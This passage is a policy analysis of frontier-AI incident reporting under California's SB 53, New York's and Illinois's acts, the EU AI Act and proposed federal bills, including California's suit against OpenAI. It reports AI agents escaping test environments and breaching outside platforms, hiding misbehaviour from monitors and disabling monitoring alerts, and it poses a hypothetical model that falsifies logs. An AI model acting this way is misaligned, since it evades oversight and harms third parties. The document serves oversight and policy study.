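Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect the confidential information they obtain under the Act, including trade secrets. The Commission has been cautious about disclosure and would not give even the date of OpenAI's report on the German wiki.

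### The yearly summaries

Beginning on 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed since the previous one. These reports will be the public's main official source on reported incidents, and the first should cover 2026. Cal OES must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and anything that other laws forbid it to disclose.

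The office must send the summary to the Legislature and the Governor. The section does not require the office to publish it, although such documents normally become public once the Legislature has them. Under an earlier draft, the Attorney General would have published a yearly summary of all critical incident and whistleblower reports, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

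New York's summaries begin a year later, on 1 January 2028, and have the same exclusions. Unlike California's, they must also include any information DIGIT considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, any changes to the act it recommends, and other relevant developments. DIGIT could therefore discuss an event like the Hugging Face breach even if no developer had to report it.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) says the Illinois act requires developers to publish a high-level summary of each independent audit within 30 days of receiving the audit report, but it does not mention a yearly incident summary. Article 55 of the EU AI Act does not require the AI Office to publish any summary of the incidents reported to it.

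As of early December 2026, Cal OES does not appear to have published a summary or count of the reports it has received. The first summary is not yet due, and it may well contain no incidents. Mission Local reported that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the law's reporting thresholds when the law passed. The California governor's announcement referred to dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms, but most of these would not count under the law because nobody was hurt.

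A count of zero reports would be hard to interpret. It could mean that nothing dangerous happened, that developers failed to notice what did, that the events fell outside the four categories, or that a company ignored the law. Cal OES could not easily tell these apart, because a developer with no incidents also files nothing. Many regulators solve this with a nil return, a regular statement that there is nothing to report. If SB 53 required nil returns, a company concealing an incident would need a named official to make a false statement, instead of simply filing nothing.

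### One or two incidents among a handful of companies

When a summary describes an incident, removing the developer's name may not hide its identity. Suppose the law covers six companies and the summary describes one incident. An outsider guessing at random has a one in six chance of naming the right company, and each of the other five companies has a one in five chance because it knows that it filed nothing. If the summary adds that the company was testing an unreleased model's hacking skills, perhaps only two of the six fit. A news story from the same month could then identify the company.

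The companies that were not involved also have a reason to say so. Five public denials would identify the sixth company even if Cal OES did not name it. Partial anonymity can be unfair too, since readers may blame a company that had an unrelated outage that month.

The table shows three ways in which a California summary could describe the March 2028 theft.

| Possible entry | Does it hide the company? | What it teaches |
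|---|---|---|
| "The office reviewed one incident." | Yes | Almost nothing |
| "Thieves copied a model's weights, and one person was injured." | Only if neither the theft nor the attack has been in the news | Which category the incident belongs to |
| "In March, thieves took weights from a storage server and used them to attack a Buffalo hospital through its remote-access software." | No; it identifies the hospital and, through it, the developer | How the thieves worked, and which equipment is at risk |

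Statisticians who publish health data face a similar problem and commonly withhold any count below about ten. If California had two incidents a year, it would have to wait five years to publish a total under that rule.

If California counted three incidents in its summary for 2027 and New York counted two, readers could also infer that one incident involved a model outside New York's scope, or that DIGIT had not finished reviewing it.

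A better summary would describe causes and remedies but leave out the date, the victim and the location. "Thieves reached stored weights with an old staff password" would help other developers without identifying the victim. Cal OES may not publish anything that compromises a developer's security, so it would have to wait until the developer had fixed the weakness. It is also doubtful whether an account of a single event counts as "aggregated". New York's office has a firmer basis for publishing such lessons, since it must include whatever it considers relevant to safety.

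Anonymity has no value when the company has already announced the incident, as OpenAI did in July 2026. California's section makes no exception for this, so Cal OES might still have to leave out the developer's name.

### Fines for not reporting

| Law | Maximum fine for failing to report | Who can be fined | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | Large frontier developers | Attorney General |
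| New York | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Large frontier developers | Attorney General |
| Illinois | Civil penalties | Large frontier developers | Attorney General |
| EU AI Act | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Any provider with the duty | European Commission |

The California figure comes from O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025), the New York figures from the New York State Senate's text, and the European figures from Article 101 of the AI Act. Crowell & Moring confirms that the Illinois Attorney General may seek civil penalties but gives no amount.

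The state fines are small for the companies that face them. If a developer with $20 billion in revenue hid three incidents, California could fine it up to $3 million and New York up to $7 million, together 0.05 per cent of its revenue. The European Commission could fine the same company up to $600 million. New York's escalating scale matters mainly for repeated concealment, and its courts must base each fine on the severity of the violation.

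The states can fine only large developers, so a start-up that conceals a death caused by its frontier model breaks SB 53 but owes no penalty under it. Compliance costs, the usual reason for sparing small companies, are a weak reason here because the state report is among the cheapest duties in the act. In Europe the start-up could face a fine of up to €15 million.

The start-up might still face legal action in California. The state's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful business practices, and courts have long allowed the Attorney General to use it against companies that break other statutes. The start-up would argue that legislators deliberately limited SB 53's fines to large developers, so the state may not impose one under another law. This argument is stronger against a fine than against a court order to file the missing report.

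An official first has to find out that an incident took place, most likely from an employee, a victim, a journalist or another government that received a report. If states shared reports, one filed in New York would expose a company that had filed nothing in California. The Attorney General would then have to prove that the event fitted one of the four categories, and the evidence would usually be in the developer's own logs.

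None of the three state acts lets victims or other private parties sue over an unfiled report. The injured patient in Buffalo could still sue under ordinary injury law. New York's act expressly preserves rights and remedies under other laws.

New York is hiring people to enforce these rules. On 17 November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced a new AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit, to be led by Cristy Phillips, a lawyer from her Economic Justice Division, EconoTimes reported. DIGIT can itself impose penalties for some registration failures, but only the Attorney General can seek one for a missing incident report.

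### California's suit against OpenAI

California has not needed SB 53 to investigate a developer. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026, weeks after a Cal OES official told legislators that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the act's reporting threshold, and subpoenaed the company on 30 September. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that OpenAI said that day it had sent notices to 100 outside organisations about misaligned activity by its models. SB 53 did not require any of those notices.

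A subpoena can cover questions that OpenAI's voluntary disclosures left out. Mission Local reported that METR and Redwood's review covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers, unlike Bonta's office, had also agreed not to examine how well the company investigated and fixed the problem.

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance. Neither is SB 53, and neither depends on whether OpenAI owed Cal OES a report. The nuisance claim is that unsafe testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. The unfair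 competition claim is based largely on the company's public assurances that it tested its models under strict control.

SB 53 could still support the state's case, because the ban on unlawful practices lets the state cite violations of other statutes. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. SB 53 forbids similar conduct, since a large developer must comply with its published framework and may not make materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. Those duties apply whether or not an incident is reportable.

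According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, a number the reporting system had not produced. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, which left more than 50 unknown to the public. Most of those were probably not critical safety incidents, since SB 53's loss-of-control category requires death or bodily injury.

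Some of the alleged conduct is closer to the deception category, which does not require a victim. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". Bonta also cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents used internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If agents did this deceptively during ordinary work, OpenAI would have to decide whether the conduct demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

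OpenAI disputes these allegations. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit singles out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has engaged constructively with the Attorney General. The complaint, however, alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about.

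The state is asking for up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two defendants, the maximum would be $400,000 in total, less than the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. If it counted each misled customer as a violation, 100,000 customers would bring the maximum to $500 million in total. The state also wants the company to return money it obtained improperly, give up profits from the alleged practices and stop those practices. An order changing how OpenAI tests its models would probably affect public safety more than any of the payments.

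The suit may also discourage other developers from volunteering counts of their own failures to officials, because OpenAI's count of its failures now appears in a complaint against it.

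## Proposals to widen the duty

On 21 August 2026, a month after admitting that its models had breached Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The company had not supported the bill until Newsom signed it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, no other major AI laboratory had yet asked for changes. The Legislature was then in the last days of its session, and the definition of a critical safety incident has not changed since Newsom signed the bill.

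In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The resulting recommendations, published in November, include expanded incident reporting. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with the Legislature from January on "full incident reporting" (Governor of California, 2026, *What they are saying*). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said the reporting proposals were very close to what he would have recommended, but warned that a lot depends on the legislative text.

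Under two bills in Congress, developers would report incidents to the Department of Commerce. Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) dates from June and deals only with reporting. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, would make reporting one part of a wider federal regime.

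### Events that harmed nobody

The first of seven recommendations in Zaheed Kara's September brief for GovAI is to make near misses reportable. Hoefer gave the usual argument that near misses can reveal what nearly fails repeatedly, which a single accident does not show. The visa applications that Anthropic's model kept filing are an example.

Arnold and Llerena would at least require developers to report stolen weights and loss of control even when nobody is hurt. They argue that officials would learn little new from a law limited to mass harm. More broadly, they want the duty to depend on whether an event would change officials' understanding of the risk, for example because it was unexpected or exposed a security failure. Because the state reports are so short, they think a wider range of events could qualify, and legislators could keep the narrow categories for more demanding disclosures.

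The FRONTIER Act's four categories of incident resemble California's, but they would cover any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control. This broader definition would also close the gap in the states' 24-hour emergency rule, because a developer would have to warn a law enforcement agency of an imminent attack with stolen weights before anyone was hurt.

Moran's bill goes further, covering attempts to steal model weights that had a credible prospect of success, and behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive its operators or resist shutdown. It also covers some discoveries that are not incidents, such as finding that a model could materially help someone build a biological weapon. The table applies the proposed definitions to events from earlier sections, assuming that each law covers the developer and the model.

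| Event | State acts now | FRONTIER Act | Moran's bill | OpenAI's request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models breach Hugging Face | Arguable; California officials said no | Yes, as a loss of control | Yes | Yes |
| Thieves copy a model's weights; no injuries | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| An intruder tries to steal the weights and fails | No | No, unless the intruder reached the weights | Yes, if the attempt could credibly have succeeded | No |
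| A model falsifies logs to hide that it switched off a monitor | Yes, if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | The same, or arguably as a loss of control | Yes | No |
| A model files 20 real visa applications during a test | No | Arguable, because the bill does not define loss of control | Arguable | No |

Moran's bill has a separate near-miss category for events in which serious harm was reasonably likely and only something unrelated to the developer's safeguards prevented it, such as luck or a user's incompetence. A developer would have to report that its model gave a poisoner a workable recipe he failed to follow, but not that its last filter blocked the recipe after four others had failed. This condition keeps routine successes out of the reporting system, but it also excludes cases in which nearly all the safeguards failed. The federal agencies' voluntary guidance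 omits the condition and defines a near miss as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

The main objection to requiring reports of near misses is that there would be too many. If six companies each reported 80 losses of control a year, about the total that OpenAI disclosed to California's Attorney General, an office would receive 480 reports. At one working day per report, reviewing them would take about two full-time staff, which is a lot for New York's DIGIT today but a small expense for a state. A looser definition that included every monitoring alert would be unworkable because so many alerts are false. The objection therefore supports defining near misses carefully more than it supports excluding them.

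A duty to report near misses could also discourage developers from looking for them, because a company with good monitoring would report more than one with poor monitoring. Arnold and Llerena saw a similar problem with risk assessments. If only assessments trigger reports and there is no minimum standard for them, companies have an incentive to do fewer. They proposed setting minimum standards and letting companies anonymize and aggregate their reports, so that officials get the information without punishing whoever found the problem.

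### Compulsory and voluntary channels

Other industries have faced the same choices. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) first used a literature review to identify seven ways in which reporting systems differ:

- the policy goal;
- who submits and receives reports;
- the type of incident;
- how far the risk must have materialized;
- how officials enforce reporting;
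- whether reporters are anonymous;
- what happens after a report.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries to draw lessons for the United States. Its working definition of an incident includes near misses as well as events that caused harm. It gives compulsory thresholds and voluntary channels separate roles, so legislators could use both. It also distinguishes systems run by regulators from those run by agencies with no regulatory power.

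American aviation has both mandatory and voluntary reporting. Aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents. Pilots can also report their own mistakes and close calls to a confidential system run by NASA, which does not regulate them. If a pilot files within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally not impose a penalty for an inadvertent violation. The NASA system receives tens of thousands of reports a year, mostly about events that no law requires anyone to report.

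Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposed a similar combination for AI in March 2024, with compulsory reports for covered incidents, voluntary reports for other incidents and a channel for the public. The aviation example supports compulsory reporting for a short list of near misses, such as stolen weights and escapes from testing, and a voluntary channel for the rest. But aviation's voluntary reports come from thousands of individual pilots, who gain personal protection by filing. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, and each would weigh a voluntary report against the risk of drawing attention to itself. A voluntary channel alone would therefore probably work less well for AI than for aviation.

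### Training, testing and internal use

GovAI also recommended covering incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. In Europe this would settle whether the AI Act's exemption for testing before release applies when a test goes wrong. In California it would change less, because SB 53 already covers internal use, and the main obstacle in the Hugging Face case was the harm requirement.

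OpenAI's request would change the outcome by adding a kind of event, the potential serious incident. OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models for these incidents during training and evaluation, and defined them as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The word "could" suggests that the model need not succeed. But the definition fits the Hugging Face breach so closely that it leaves out most other dangers, including stolen weights, deception of the developer, and attacks that destroy data without exposing it.

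Reactions to the request were mixed. Nathan Calvin, who has followed OpenAI's dealings with the bill, wrote on X that the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers, and that it helped to have OpenAI say so. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, pointed out that less than a year earlier some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws.

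Monitoring costs much more than reporting. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, safer training and evaluation took substantial engineering work and computing power and delayed its research. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such costs could create a "moat" around established developers. OpenAI warned Newsom in 2025 that early-stage teams often cannot absorb compliance costs.

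A law could avoid much of this problem by requiring every frontier developer to report the incidents it discovers, but requiring only large frontier developers to monitor continuously. A start-up that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has the resources to file a one-page report. But a start-up that does not monitor its models will discover few incidents, so the exemption would leave a gap in reporting. Kimura also accepted that the safeguards might be necessary even if they help OpenAI.

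A wider duty also has to avoid discouraging tests for dangerous behaviour. The state acts exclude such tests from their deception category. Moran's bill has a narrower exclusion, which applies only if the behaviour comes solely from a test designed to produce it, the model is not in production deployment, and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in deployment. The last condition could remove much of the protection, because researchers run such tests largely to learn how a model might behave in use.

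Reporting rules for testing would work better if outside testers also had to report incidents to the developer promptly. Fischer and Presta reported that Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only after the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

Arnold and Llerena expect internal use to become the more important source of information, because developers will usually use their most capable models internally first, sometimes with fewer safeguards, and the gap between those models and public ones may grow. They favour periodic reports on internal use, partly because a regular schedule gives companies less reason to rush an assessment before a release. They also criticise limits in some state laws on sharing the summaries that large developers already submit. They argue that a finding about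 national security is of little use if it stays in a state agency that cannot act on it.

### Independent investigations

Because developers report on their own failures, GovAI recommended independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Neither the state acts nor the EU regime requires them. METR and Redwood's analysis of the Hugging Face breach shows the value of outside investigators, but also that a company can limit what they examine when the inquiry is voluntary.

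Arnold and Llerena listed questions that a short report leaves unanswered, including how hard the test environment was to escape, whether the instructions put unusual pressure on the models, whether similar incidents had happened before, and how long the company took to detect and contain the breach. Answering them requires the power to demand logs and interview staff.

Moran's bill would let the Secretary of Commerce subpoena records and witnesses, but only to check compliance with the reporting law, not to investigate more generally why a model escaped. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years to hire a licensed independent verification organization, which would have access to unredacted records and report at least every six months. This would help an investigator who already knew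 the company's systems, but it is an inspection regime and would not cover an incident at a smaller developer.

CSET's 2024 proposal included an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents, much as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents. The board does not regulate airlines, and federal law bars litigants from using its reports in damages suits, so witnesses have less reason to withhold information. The closest American equivalent for cyberattacks, the Cyber Safety Review Board, began work in 2022 without subpoena power or its own statute. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025, during an inquiry into Chinese hacking of telephone companies. An AI board created without legislation would be as easy to close.

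Companies worry that investigators would leak their trade secrets or descriptions of unfixed flaws. The FRONTIER Act's audit rules suggest a way to reduce this risk. They let a company restrict copying and note-taking and require auditors to work on its premises. Keeping investigators independent is harder. Bullock noted that the California recommendations leave the Legislature to decide who pays and chooses the verification organizations. An investigator that depends on the developer for its next contract will find it harder to write a critical report, so a public body should choose the investigator even if the developer pays.

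An investigation helps other developers only if they learn the result. GovAI would also require developers to plan how they will fix a failure, have officials check that they fixed it, and have the lessons shared across the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already have a voluntary agreement to share information. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats involving unauthorized access to models, and capabilities of concern, but it is unclear how the companies use it.

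### Protection for candid early reports

GovAI recommended testing safe harbours, which are legal protections for companies that report early and candidly. Moran's bill contains a broad safe harbour that would bar anyone from using a report, or material created solely to prepare it, as evidence against the developer in a civil, criminal or administrative case. It would also bar governments from using the submitted information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it, and would exempt the report from public records laws.

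Under the bill's exceptions, officials could still use the information to respond to a danger or to enforce the reporting duty. A developer would also remain liable for the incident if someone proved the case from information obtained independently. In the March 2028 theft, the injured patient's lawyers could not use the report, but they could demand the logs of the failed intrusion in January, because those logs existed before the report. They could also demand a timeline that staff used for both the report and the network repair, but not one written only for the report.

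The protection might still be too broad. If a state attorney general learned of an incident only from a shared report and then subpoenaed the company's logs, the company would argue that the attorney general had not obtained the logs independently. The ban on using the information "to regulate" could also stop an agency from tightening a company's safety requirements after learning that those requirements had failed. A company with damaging information would then have a strong reason to report it, because reporting would limit how the state could use it.

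How much protection developers need depends on the kind of liability they fear. Fischer and Presta noted that the main federal hacking statute requires proof of intentional unauthorized access, which is hard to establish when an AI system acts by itself. Criminal liability for a breakout is therefore a weaker deterrent to reporting than it may seem. Developers have more reason to fear civil suits, as California's case against OpenAI shows. But OpenAI gave its count of losses of control during an investigation, so a safe harbour for incident reports would not have kept that count out of the complaint.

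A narrower safe harbour would protect the wording of a prompt report but not the underlying facts, and a company that filed late or lied would lose it. It would encourage candour without settling who pays for the harm. GovAI's proposed pilot makes sense because there is little evidence of how much more AI developers would disclose with this protection. If reports did not arrive earlier or contain more detail, legislators could let the protection lapse.

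Confidentiality also matters more as reports become more detailed. A government database of recent escapes and unfixed flaws at six leading companies would be a target for any foreign intelligence service. The FRONTIER Act would limit access to staff with a specific need to know. Moran's bill protects the reports from public release, but requires the Secretary to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of the more urgent ones within 48 hours. It would be safer to tell them that an incident had occurred and leave the technical details with Commerce.

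### Changing the definition by rule

Arnold and Llerena argued that an agency should have narrow power to adjust what developers must report. Some events will become familiar and stop being worth reporting, while others will turn out to matter in unexpected ways. The statutory definitions cannot adjust to such changes. More than four months after the Hugging Face breach, none of the three states has changed its definitions.

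In a Carnegie report, Ziosi and colleagues describe the underlying difficulty as an evidence dilemma. Governments may entrench rules that do not work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later decisions, but think California must ensure that developers report enough information about serious incidents. A power to adjust the definition would suit that approach, because each year's reports could inform the next year's rule.

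Moran's bill would let the Secretary add any capability or incident relating to serious harm to national security or public safety, and decide which models the law covers. The FRONTIER Act would let the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security require more information in each report, but not add new kinds of incident. The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, and so could not respond if more efficient training took capable models out of the law's scope. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an online commentary, criticises this limit.

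Agency discretion makes it harder for developers to know in advance what they must record. An administration that disliked the law could also use that discretion to narrow the definition. A statute could limit both problems by setting a minimum list that the agency may add to but not shorten, and by requiring public comment and notice before any change. The FRONTIER Act already has a notice period for its thresholds, under which a change would take effect no earlier than 180 days after publication.

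### Open models and agents below the computing threshold

In October, Matias and Zhang (2026) of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University summarized a memo on New York's law in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. They argued that computing thresholds cannot account for AI agents, because an agent's danger depends on its autonomy, where people use it and what tools it has. As an example, they cited University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm (a program that spreads by itself between machines) that adapted its strategy as it spread.

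Matias and Zhang propose that incident reporting cover the whole supply chain, from the developer to the companies that build agents and the organizations that use them, because developers usually cannot see what others do with released weights. They also propose setting standards for incident reports and building infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, since New York's law gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting.

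Such a duty would be difficult to apply because it could reach so many people. Matias and Zhang noted that developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. Many come from individuals or small teams who keep no logs and may no longer maintain the tools. A compulsory duty on all these developers would be almost impossible to enforce, and most reports would concern trivial failures.

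A duty based on use would be more manageable. A hospital or bank that gives an agent control over important systems has staff, records and existing reporting duties, whereas a hobbyist who wrote one of the agent's tools may have none of these. Moran's bill partly addresses the problem for developers, because the Secretary could set capability thresholds and cover anyone who fine-tunes a model to the point where it meets them. Someone who removed the safeguards from an open model might then have to report incidents, though a person who did so for criminal purposes would be unlikely to comply.

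California's recommendations would also make heavy spending on AI research enough to classify a company as a large frontier developer, even if it has little revenue. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI developers, welcomed this proposal. The FRONTIER Act uses a similar test, with a minimum of $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Neither change would affect small open models.

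### Whether Congress should decide

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The draft would have required developers to report incidents to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with penalties of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. It would also have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, ArcaMax reported. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

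The FRONTIER Act has stricter reporting rules than the state laws. It combines the wider definition with New York's and Illinois's 72-hour deadline, and fines can reach $1 million for each day a violation continues. A report filed 30 days late could bring a fine of up to $30 million, compared with $1 million in California. The fines apply to every frontier developer, including start-ups that the states cannot fine. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue.

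In return, states could no longer impose their own new duties on the same subjects. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists incident reporting among these subjects and names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that backs the bill, says the bill would take precedence over new state laws. The two descriptions leave some doubt about how much of the existing state duties would survive.

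Supporters of the FRONTIER Act prefer uniform standards to fifty different sets of state rules, as co-sponsor Scott Peters said in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. This argument is weak for incident reporting now, because the three states share one definition. It would be stronger if California added near misses and New York added agents.

States would also be unable to correct mistakes in a uniform federal rule. If Congress left out near misses, for example, no state could add them. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That argument supports caution about prescriptive safety standards, but it also favours letting states keep experimenting with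 reporting. A compromise would be a federal minimum that states could exceed, with a single federal form so that companies need not file the same facts several times.

OpenAI prefers what it calls reverse federalism, in which states adopt compatible laws that eventually become the national standard. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wants a national law in the first part of 2027. Moran separated reporting from the larger package because he thought a standalone bill had a better chance of bipartisan support, PYMNTS reported.

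LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as H.R. 9925, pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. If California widened its definition before Congress acted, the wider state duty would apply until a federal law displaced it.
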